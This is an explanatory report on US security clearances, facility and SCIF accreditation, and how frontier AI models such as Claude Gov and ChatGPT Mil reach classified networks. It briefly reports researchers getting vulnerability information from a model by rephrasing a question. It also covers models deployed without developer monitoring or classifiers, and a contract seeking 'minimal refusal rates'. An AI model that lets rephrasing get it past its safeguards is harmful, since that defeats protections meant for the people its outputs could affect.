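# Security clearances and classified work inside frontier AI companies

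## What are security clearances, and how does an AI company get them?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. In the United States, federal agencies grant clearances to soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors, which now include the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) have all taken on work for American defence or intelligence agencies, and all four have advertised for people to manage security for that work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, which are kept apart from the internet. It says it has supported the American military since June 2024.

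For classified work, the government has to clear the employees, approve the company through a facility clearance, and approve the rooms where anyone reads, discusses or stores classified material. Different offices grant these approvals at different speeds, and a company can hold one for a long time without the others.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines classified information as information that the government designates as requiring protection against unauthorised disclosure. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Under the order, officials may classify information only if the government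 owns it, controls it, or produced or commissioned it. A discovery that an AI company makes with its own money on its own computers is therefore not classified, however dangerous it may be. The main exception is nuclear-weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret from the moment anyone writes it down.

Besides the levels, which are based on the harm disclosure could cause, other controls restrict access by subject. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material, typically about sources and methods, and a person needs a further approval for each compartment of it. Special access programmes similarly restrict information about particularly sensitive projects, mostly military ones, such as a new weapon. "TS/SCI" in a job advertisement means a Top Secret clearance plus eligibility for SCI. Some agencies also ask applicants to take a polygraph. The counterintelligence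 version covers espionage, sabotage and leaks, and the full-scope version adds questions about the applicant's personal conduct.

Cleared people are also subject to need to know, the rule that they may see only the classified information their job requires, so a Top Secret clearance on its own gives access to very little. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees government vetting, reflects this by counting eligible people who have access separately from those who don't.

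### One employee's path

OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* posting contains an unusually full list of what it takes to get a technology worker into a classified programme. The job is on the company's Industrial Security team, in San Francisco or Washington, and pays $126,000 to $175,000. The specialist manages a "high-volume operational queue" of colleagues at various stages of approval. Suppose one of them is an engineer whom OpenAI wants to put on a contract with an intelligence agency.

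The engineer cannot apply alone. An employer has to request the clearance, and it needs a classified contract or a similar government requirement to justify the request. This condition is in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, or NISPOM, the rulebook for contractors that the Department of Defense (2020) made a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. Under the same rule, a company must limit its requests to the minimum the work needs and may not build up a reserve of cleared employees. OpenAI therefore could not clear its whole research staff as a precaution, even if all of them were willing and were US citizens, as the rules require with narrow exceptions.

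OpenAI's specialist first checks whether the engineer already holds a clearance. For contractors, this usually means looking in DISS, the Pentagon's record of clearance eligibility. The intelligence agencies have their own database, Scattered Castles. If neither has an entry, the engineer fills in a long questionnaire (for decades Standard Form 86) through an online system called eApp. It covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests, much of it over the past seven or ten years. Fingerprints are submitted through another system, SWFT. Mistakes at this stage cause delays. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers on a recruitment site, the government rejected 3.4 percent of applications at intake in early 2026, and each rejection added 12.5 days on average.

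The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, then investigates the applicant. It checks criminal, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, its investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them.

An adjudicator, a different official from the investigator, reads the file and decides under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), in force since 2017. Its thirteen guidelines cover subjects including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, debt, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and misuse of computers. Few facts automatically disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and what has changed since, and must resolve remaining doubt in favour of national security. eCFR's *Adjudication* (1998), an earlier version of the guidelines, already describes an examination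 of "a sufficient period of a person's life" that must end in an affirmative finding, so a lack of adverse information is not enough. A contractor's employee who faces refusal receives a written statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing.

A favourable decision only makes the engineer eligible for access. OpenAI must then nominate the engineer to the particular customer, which may add its own checks or a polygraph. If the customer agrees, a security officer briefs the engineer on the rules. SCI and special access programmes also require an "indoctrination", a session at which the engineer learns what the compartment is about. The posting also mentions visit requests, which are used to notify another secure site that a cleared person is coming, and the paperwork for a military identity card and for accounts on NIPR and SIPR, the Pentagon's unclassified and Secret-level networks.

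Before seeing anything classified, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. The agreement is with the United States, so it still applies if the engineer changes employers. The signer promises to verify that recipients are authorized before giving them classified information, including unmarked or spoken information, and to ask an official when unsure whether something is classified. A signer who breaches the agreement can lose the clearance and the job, and can be prosecuted. The government may also seek a court order to stop a disclosure, and the signer assigns to it in advance any money a disclosure might earn. These obligations apply during access and "at all times thereafter", unless the government releases the signer in writing. Access to SCI requires a second agreement, Form 4414, under which the signer must submit certain writings for government review before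 showing them to anyone else, even after leaving the company.

A clearance carries duties for as long as a person holds it. SEAD 3, a companion directive that the 2020 regulation extended to all cleared contractor staff, requires people to report foreign travel, continuing contacts with foreigners and various events in their private lives. Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist* posting, from August 2026, includes receiving these reports among the job's duties and calls for sound judgement on ambiguous cases. Until the early 2020s the government reinvestigated cleared people every few years. It now uses automated "continuous vetting", which searches official records all the time and sends an alert when, for example, an arrest appears. An AI researcher who has family abroad and often travels to conferences will probably notice the reporting duties more than the original investigation.

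When the engineer leaves the programme or the company, a security officer debriefs them, ends their access, reminds them that the agreement still holds and closes their entry in the government's records. The engineer may remain eligible for access after this, so another employer with a classified contract can hire them without restarting the clearance process.

### How long it takes

Official figures measure different parts of this process, and the ones for contractors are relevant to an AI company. DCSA presents them to an advisory committee of officials and industry representatives. In the latest set, from mid-2026, published by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, a first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days from end to end: 20 for the application, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for the decision, which is the longest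 stage for both clearances.

Government-wide figures look much better. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), the Performance Accountability Council reported that the investigation alone averaged 60 days for cases that include Top Secret and 40 for those that include Secret. A quarter earlier, the council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) had described averages of 57 and 44 days as the fastest in over a decade. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases, and the council expects them to worsen once it counts every case. The number of investigations pending at DCSA had also grown, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000.

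Part of the difference lies in who is applying. As ClearanceJobs (2026) points out, the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits. For the last quarter of 2025 both populations have end-to-end figures, contractors from ClearanceJobs (2026) and everyone together from Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, another guide for employers:

| What the clock measures | Who | Secret | Top Secret |
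|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, mid-2026 (ClearanceJobs) | Contractors | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole process, October–December 2025 (ClearanceJobs) | Contractors, fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole process, October–December 2025 (Jones) | Government-wide | 92 days (at first 104) | 205 days |
| Investigation only, April–June 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | DCSA cases, fastest 90% | 40 days | 60 days |

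None of these numbers is reliable to the day. Jones noticed that the council had changed its Secret figure from 104 days to 92 between two reports without mentioning it. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20 percent. A contractor's employee with no clearance should probably expect to wait six to eight months, plus more time for SCI.

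There are two ways to shorten the wait. One is a preliminary decision, which lets a person start work after early checks while the investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting benefit from one, though only about half of agencies supplied data. It helps less with intelligence work, because an interim clearance does not usually give access to SCI. The other is to hire someone the government has already cleared. Within the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since September 2025), accepting an existing clearance takes about two days. This largely explains why the AI companies' security postings ask applicants to hold an active Top Secret clearance when they apply, and it gives former soldiers, officials and defence contractors a head start of most of a year over an equally able engineer from a university.

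### A company's path

A company cannot start the process by itself either. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the section of the NISPOM rule on facility clearances, requires a legitimate government need for the company to see classified material. In practice, the company's sponsor is an agency that wants to give it a contract or a cleared contractor that wants it as a subcontractor. The contract's DD 254 form sets out the level of classified access the work involves and where it may take place. DCSA then checks, on the Pentagon's behalf, whether the company exists under US law, whether it has a record of integrity, and who runs and owns it.

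Relying on a government sponsor makes a company's access to classified work fragile. Anthropic fell out with the Department of War in 2026 over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its share prospectus warns that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But the company's August posting describes casework on contracts with both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so the dispute had not ended all of its classified work.

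Three company officials must hold a clearance at the same level as the facility's: the senior management official, who is usually the chief executive; the facility security officer, who runs the programme day to day; and the official in charge of guarding against insider threats. According to the eCFR, the company must also list anyone who holds a majority interest or who can directly or indirectly influence its management or classified work. The government either requires each of them to hold a clearance or allows the board to exclude them formally by resolution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a parallel rule, reprinted on CustomsMobile as *Key personnel*, with model wording stating that the excluded directors "may not require, may not have, and can be effectively excluded from access" to the classified information the organisation receives.

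Deciding who belongs on the list takes some thought at an AI company with an unusual structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale, describes a company of the seven co-founders that will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust that can generally choose a majority of the board. Under the rule's wording, the founders and directors would all seem to belong on the list, and perhaps the trustees too, though their influence is indirect. Any of them who chose exclusion would oversee the business without being able to look into part of it.

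Rank-and-file employees can go through vetting at the same time as the company, but none of them may see anything classified until both the employee and the company have been approved, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile.

**Foreign ownership.** The government also asks whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company declares its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income on a standard form. If a foreign interest could affect the classified work, the company has to reduce the risk to get or keep a clearance. For a small stake, it may be enough for the board to pass a resolution that acknowledges the foreign investor and bars it from classified information. If a foreign investor has a board seat or outright control, the government wants stronger measures, such as outside directors who hold clearances, a security committee or, in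 the hardest cases, a trust or proxy arrangement that takes away the owner's votes. This question matters for AI developers because they have raised money all over the world. Anthropic, for example, named the Qatar Investment Authority among its investors in September 2025.

Some foreign-controlled companies also need a finding that giving them the most sensitive kinds of information serves the national interest. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) arranged for agencies to make that finding alongside the clearance decision, so that it need not take extra time. For SCI, nuclear-weapons data and the material that protects government communications, however, the agency that controls the information must also agree, and the company has to wait for that agreement.

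The government normally clears a parent company before its subsidiary, but it may exclude the parent from the clearance process if the subsidiary will do all the classified work, according to the rules posted on CustomsMobile. Google's structure would suit this provision because a separate subsidiary, Google Public Sector, handles its government business.

A facility clearance lets a company's cleared employees see classified information, for instance in a customer's building, but the company needs separate approval to store any itself. For sensitive compartmented information (SCI), it needs a SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited for handling such material. Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical specifications require soundproof walls, controlled doors, alarms, limits on wiring and, where necessary, shielding against electronic emissions. People must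 leave their phones outside. The company describes the SCIF in a Fixed Facility Checklist, and an official from the sponsoring agency inspects the space and decides whether to accredit it.

OpenAI has staff for each part of this. One San Francisco posting covers the checklists, the construction and the dealings with government agencies and design engineers, and mentions "sensitive R&D initiatives" alongside public-sector projects. A more senior role, *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, pays $158,000 to $225,000 and runs all SCI and special access work. The manager oversees the accreditation of secure rooms, turns the customers' security guides into company procedure, and may stop work that would break the rules. Candidates need a current counterintelligence polygraph before they apply.

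xAI's *Facility Security Officer* posting, now closed, suggests a company at an earlier stage. The duties included "searching for and validating" SCIFs in the cities where xAI operates, which sounds more like finding existing rooms than building new ones, and drawing up the paperwork for facility clearances with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The officer had to be able to reach the facility within 30 minutes, on some nights and weekends too. By the time of xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* posting for government infrastructure, the company was recruiting engineers to install and run hardware at classified computing sites. Its parent SpaceX's *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* (2026) posting, from May, is for a similar security post at its California offices.

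### What the postings reveal about scale

Anthropic's programme began with safety testing. An early Anthropic advertisement for a facility security officer tied the job to tests, run with government agencies, of whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Head of Public Sector Security* posting, from early 2025, still described guiding the company through the facility-clearance process, months after its models had reached classified networks. A cleared cloud provider or contractor can host a model even if the model's developer has no facility clearance. By August 2026 Anthropic was referring to its facility clearances in the plural, but it told applicants that they would be only the second hire on the industrial security team since the programme began.

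Google seems more established in classified work. A 2025 Google advertisement mentions "multiple large-scale classified contracts", and the company has since sought someone to lead both the clearance process and its public-sector subsidiary's insider-threat and counterintelligence programmes.

Job advertisements show what a company intends to do and which skills it lacks, but they are weak evidence of what it already has. An advertisement for someone to accredit a SCIF, for example, does not prove that the SCIF exists. Better evidence is hard to find because none of the four companies publishes how many cleared employees or accredited rooms it has. The advertised government work also extends beyond classified work. Anthropic, for instance, has advertised a public-sector compliance role for which an active clearance is an advantage but not a requirement.

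### Classification, export control and company secrets

News reports often confuse three kinds of restriction that have different legal bases. Classification protects the government's secrets. Export control governs who may receive a technology, whether or not it is secret. Commercial secrecy protects a company's own information, such as its training methods and its models' weights, the billions of numbers that define a model. The quickest way to tell the restrictions apart is by who can lift them. Only the government can declassify a document, the Commerce or State Department can license an export, and a company can publish its own research whenever it likes.

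Job advertisements show how clearance requirements differ from export rules and company confidentiality. Google (2026) requires a US citizen for a security post in its public-sector arm, citing potential access to classified information as a reason. For a security officer post, xAI cites the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's export rules for military technology, and accepts permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as well as citizens. OpenAI's advertisement for a personnel security specialist is about government secrets, but it ends with a standard paragraph requiring the employee to keep the company's own information confidential, a duty unrelated to clearances.

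Export controls can restrict products that are already on public sale. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fortune (2026) reported. One of them, Fable, had already been released, and Amazon researchers had reportedly found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from it just by rephrasing a question. The order restricted access by nationality rather than security clearance, and it did not classify the models.

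Most frontier research falls under export control and commercial secrecy rather than classification, because companies do it with their own money on their own unclassified computers, where the government has no power to classify it. Classification usually applies later, when a finished model is used with government data. In the xAI infrastructure job, for example, uncleared engineers write the software and prepare the system images outside the classified site. Updates then enter the site on physical media or through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, and a cleared engineer installs them. The weights of the model running there are still xAI's trade secret, and export rules may still limit who can have them. But an intelligence analyst's question to the model may be Top Secret, and the xAI employee who trained the model may have no right to read that question.

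## Which AI models run only for the government?

Several AI models, or copies of them, are available only to the US government and its contractors. They include Anthropic's Claude Gov, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that military staff use on classified networks. Some are commercial models that a cloud company has installed on separate computers. Others behave differently from the public product, for instance by refusing fewer requests. Companies tend to call both kinds "custom", so it is hard to tell from a product's name how much of it is new.

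The Pentagon sorts cloud services into Impact Levels (ILs) by how sensitive their data may be. IL5 is the highest level for unclassified data, and IL6 is for Secret data. Officials use the term IL7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls "semi-official", for the most highly classified systems.

### From GPT-4 in 2024 to eight companies in 2026

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a government-only network with no internet connection. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's team had started in 2022, unsure how to do it, and that about 10,000 people could in theory use the model. Official approvals for the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds came later, in early 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

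Anthropic reached classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company that has long worked for the military and the intelligence agencies. In November 2024 the two companies announced that Claude 3 and 3.5 were available in Palantir's software, in an IL6 environment supported by Amazon's cloud. GPT-4 had apparently reached a classified network a month before Anthropic's work for the military began, but Microsoft, not OpenAI, had installed it. Anthropic can therefore still call itself the first frontier AI company to deploy on a classified network.

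ChatGPT Gov, the first product with "Gov" in its name, was not for classified work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (January 2025) offered agencies a version of ChatGPT that they could run in their own accounts on Microsoft's cloud. GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency with ChatGPT Gov* describes it as a container of code that agencies license, whereas OpenAI hosts the business version. ChatGPT Gov ran GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, under the company's standard usage policies. OpenAI expected this setup to help agencies meet security standards up to IL5 more easily, and said it was still evaluating a move to Microsoft's classified clouds.

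Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025, was for classified work from the start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models, and only people who work in classified environments could access them. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that it could run in Top Secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

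A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave prototype contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million, though the full amount was not guaranteed. The contracts were "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from many of the government's normal purchasing rules.

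In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its three million service members, civilians and contractors can use commercial models. Gemini was the first, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal is therefore for unclassified work only, though news stories about "the military's ChatGPT" can suggest otherwise. The department is developing and testing its AI for combat separately, on classified networks, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026).

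The largest expansion on those networks came on 1 May 2026, after OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified use and Anthropic had not. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists only seven companies, omitting Oracle, which announced its agreement in a press release of the same date (Oracle, 2026). The companies are to deploy their products at IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use".

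The department calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they do not all sell the same thing. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Oracle's agreement is for AI on its cloud. The department said the companies "will provide resources" for deployment, which does not mean that eight new models were running on classified networks the day of the announcement. Federal News Network found it unclear how the military would use the tools.

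By September, some of the new models were in use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, had moved months earlier. He added that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael offered no measurements, and he was an official in the middle of a lawsuit with Anthropic.

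Nearly five months after the May agreements, most people on classified networks were probably still waiting for frontier models. At a conference on 22 September, Michael's deputy James Mazol said that the Pentagon was "going to proliferate frontier models" to its Secret network (SIPR), its Top Secret network (JWICS) and special access programmes. A shortage of computing power may be one obstacle. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said at the same conference that "we don't have the capacity" to put AI into everything and that he wanted models of the right size for each job.

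### How a model reaches a classified network

The first requirement is an accredited place to run the model. For the military, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approves cloud services at each Impact Level. Intelligence systems must meet Intelligence Community Directive 503, and their buildings must meet Directive 705, the standard for SCIFs. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* says the company's Top Secret cloud opened with approval under Directive 503 and facilities accredited under Directive 705. Anthropic and Palantir's announcement described Palantir and Amazon as among "a limited number" of companies with Impact Level 6 (IL6) accreditation. A developer without its own accredited cloud has to use another company's.

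Officials have to approve an AI service even if it runs in an accredited cloud. The fullest public account of that work concerns ChatGPT Mil, which is unclassified. OpenAI and the Pentagon began on it in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official still expected it to launch in early July, but it launched at the end of August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), from Nextgov/FCW, quotes a former defence official who had taken part in such tests and called the process "arduous". The process includes finding the computers, keeping track of users and their different security conditions, gathering the data the model will draw on and anticipating what people will ask. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

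Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that the hurdle is "much higher" for Secret and Top Secret data. But a classified launch doesn't have to take longer than an unclassified one if part of the work is already done. OpenAI agreed to classified use on 27 February, and by early September people were using ChatGPT on Maven. Microsoft's classified clouds had been approved for OpenAI's models the year before, which may have helped.

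Next, the model has to move from the company's computers to a network that has no connection to them. The Pentagon does not publish its procedure for this, but tianpan.co (2026), a software engineer's blog, describes general good practice for isolated systems. Under that practice, the delivery includes the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads), any add-on weights from later training, the tools that compressed the model, the tests it had to pass before release, and the safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers. On a commercial service, the company runs the classifier as part of the safety systems around its model, but on an isolated network the model runs without it unless somebody packs, installs and maintains it.

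The company signs the package so the recipient can check that nobody has altered it, and a log records everyone who handles it. A cleared engineer may then install the files, as in the xAI job described earlier.

On an ordinary commercial service, a developer can watch for misuse, see which questions make the model fail and discover new tricks that people use to get round its safeguards. By default, it gets none of this information from a model on a classified network. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" for it after deployment, but that the Pentagon can test models beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Newsday reported that Anthropic said in the same filing that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the military's classified networks.

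The government was arguing that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, which gave the company a motive to stress how little it could do. But according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the government's lawyer conceded at a hearing that there was no evidence that Anthropic could update its model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, though an audit was under way.

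Updates have to go through the same transfer process as the original model. According to the blog, moving to a new version on a commercial service means changing a setting, while on an isolated network it requires a new signed package, security review and log entry. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, described the military's process in a court declaration summarised by AIChief. He said that an outside contractor manages the isolated system, that Anthropic has no access to it, and that the Pentagon must explicitly approve any change to the model and have someone on its side install it.

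This gives the government a stable product that the supplier cannot withdraw or quietly alter. But an old model can also stay in service long after the public has switched to newer ones, even if its developer has since found flaws in it. Removing a model is also slow. About six months after the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products, roughly a tenth of the classified work still depended on them.

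### How government versions differ from public ones

Anthropic says its Claude Gov models understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. It also says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

That last change has an innocent explanation. A document marked Secret that someone pastes into a public chatbot is quite likely a leak, so a cautious model may decline to discuss it. On a classified network such markings are routine, and a model that refused to discuss marked documents would be useless to an analyst. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. But its announcement gives no refusal rates for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change affects only the handling of marked documents or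 goes further.

Officials have mostly described how the environment ChatGPT Mil runs in differs from that of the commercial product. A defence official told Nextgov/FCW that the product had to be "separate from the commercial model" because of the sensitive data it would handle. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that this data stays inside the government's environment and is not used to train the company's public or commercial models. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT for particular tasks, and more features are planned.

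Government users can therefore have less capable AI tools than private subscribers. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The official also complained that they could not build agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps) or connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox. But the War Department had said in May that its staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal. The official and the department may mean different things by "agent".

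Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon have said they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is unsuited to combat because it needs too much connectivity and computing power. Those assurances do not necessarily apply to the classified networks, where ChatGPT now runs on Maven.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had wanted a more compliant model from OpenAI. The news site had obtained documents on the July 2025 contracts and their later amendments through a public-records lawsuit. One document, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, lists what the company was to deliver, including work to test and improve "OpenAI Mission Models" so that they do better on national security problems. The contract defines these as models that "are designed for national security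 use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said that the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the department removed it before anyone signed. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase does not appear "in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it does not cover what a superseded version contained.

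The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the records case gave conflicting answers about the document, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time. Days after that, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

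Both sides therefore accept, in effect, that the Pentagon asked for such a model. Whether OpenAI ever agreed is harder to settle. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that the company accepted an expanded P00003 that day, but not which wording it accepted. Nobody has produced a signed copy that contains the phrase. The classified-network agreement of 27 February has an item under the same heading, and the government blacked out all the text beneath it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI in a separate case, over copyright.)

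The meaning of "minimal" is uncertain too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks it probably refers to "little or no safeguards on the model". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted what Anthropic had already advertised for Claude Gov, a model that does not refuse routine classified work. But the Claude Gov announcement limits the reduction in refusals to classified information, and the definition in P00003 has no such limit. The papers do not indicate which requests a mission model should still refuse. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

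The wording would matter less on a commercial service, where a company can also monitor use and suspend accounts. On an isolated network, the developer usually cannot do either, and the model's tendency to refuse is one of the few safeguards that come with the weights.

### What the companies and the Pentagon tell each other

The same records show that, in addition to software purchases, all four July 2025 contracts include an "information sharing" provision under which each side briefs the other. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of often heavily redacted documents, describes what each side shares.

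The companies may receive sets of test questions based on military uses, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on its "operational missions and threats". The stated purpose of the briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies", which suggests that they could affect what a company builds and when it releases it. Only cleared staff with a need to know could attend a classified briefing, and they could not fully explain to uncleared colleagues why they were recommending a change.

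In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their frontier models perform, how people use them or soon might, and where the technology is heading. They comment on the department's AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to give briefings on how America's adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible deployment. Some of these exchanges take place in classified settings.

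The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers their next models might bring. According to the contracts, frontier developers can see what is coming and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". The developers do know things about unreleased models that no outsider does. Khlaaf objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies. Khlaaf would prefer independent assessments, but outside assessors would still need access to the unreleased models, which the companies control.

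Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first time anyone had explicitly spelled out the extent of the collaboration. Its outline had been public from the start. When Anthropic announced its contract in July 2025, it said it would draw on its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" and exchange technical insights, performance data and operational feedback with the department. The released papers add detail and show that the arrangement grew. Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, but the government removed their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's February amendment also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations.

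### Training on classified data

Until 2026, as far as anyone has said publicly, models on classified networks could process secret information but were not trained on it. Microsoft's GPT-4 of 2024 was "static", meaning that a user could give it a classified file and ask questions about it, but the file did not change the model. Microsoft designed it this way so that the system would not absorb secret information.

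In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified material (beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the article's opening). Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could then become part of the models themselves. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the military models as separate versions. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need clearances to see any of it. The department planned to try the method on unclassified data first.

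Training changes a model's weights, and developers have no reliable way to remove one document's influence afterward. This conflicts with the need-to-know rule. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI infrastructure company Unstructured, told Fortune (2026) that an Iraq analyst, for example, has no need to read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. He said "compartmentalization goes out the window" if both subjects go into one model and analysts from both areas use it.

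An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but that would be expensive and each model would know less. It could also keep the documents in a database that checks each user's permissions, and let a model that wasn't trained on them read only what that user may see. Static models already work much like this, but the agency would lose whatever training on the documents was supposed to add.

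The plan would bring classification closer to the companies' research. Material that incorporates classified information normally must carry the same classification, so the new weights would presumably be classified too. The developer could not bring them to its own offices, and only its cleared staff could study or improve them.

No public announcement since March indicates that this training has begun. The companies were already adapting models to military data in some form. Anthropic said in July 2025 that its prototypes would be "fine-tuned on DOD data", but didn't specify whether any of it was classified. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement has a passage on refining its mission models that might show what data the company may use, but the government has released only the passage's heading.

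## Can cleared employees check how the government uses the models?

OpenAI says its cleared employees can check how the government uses its models. When it agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, it listed cleared staff among the safeguards against using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons. The public parts of the agreement don't show that these employees can see enough to enforce those limits. They might well notice some kinds of misuse, but the government controls their access, and they could tell very few people about a violation.

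Anthropic's terms forbade the same two uses, but the company had no way to see whether the military complied. The Pentagon demanded an end to the restrictions, and Anthropic refused. The lawsuits that followed are now the main test of how far a supplier can limit the government's use of a model.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War dates from 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no use to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

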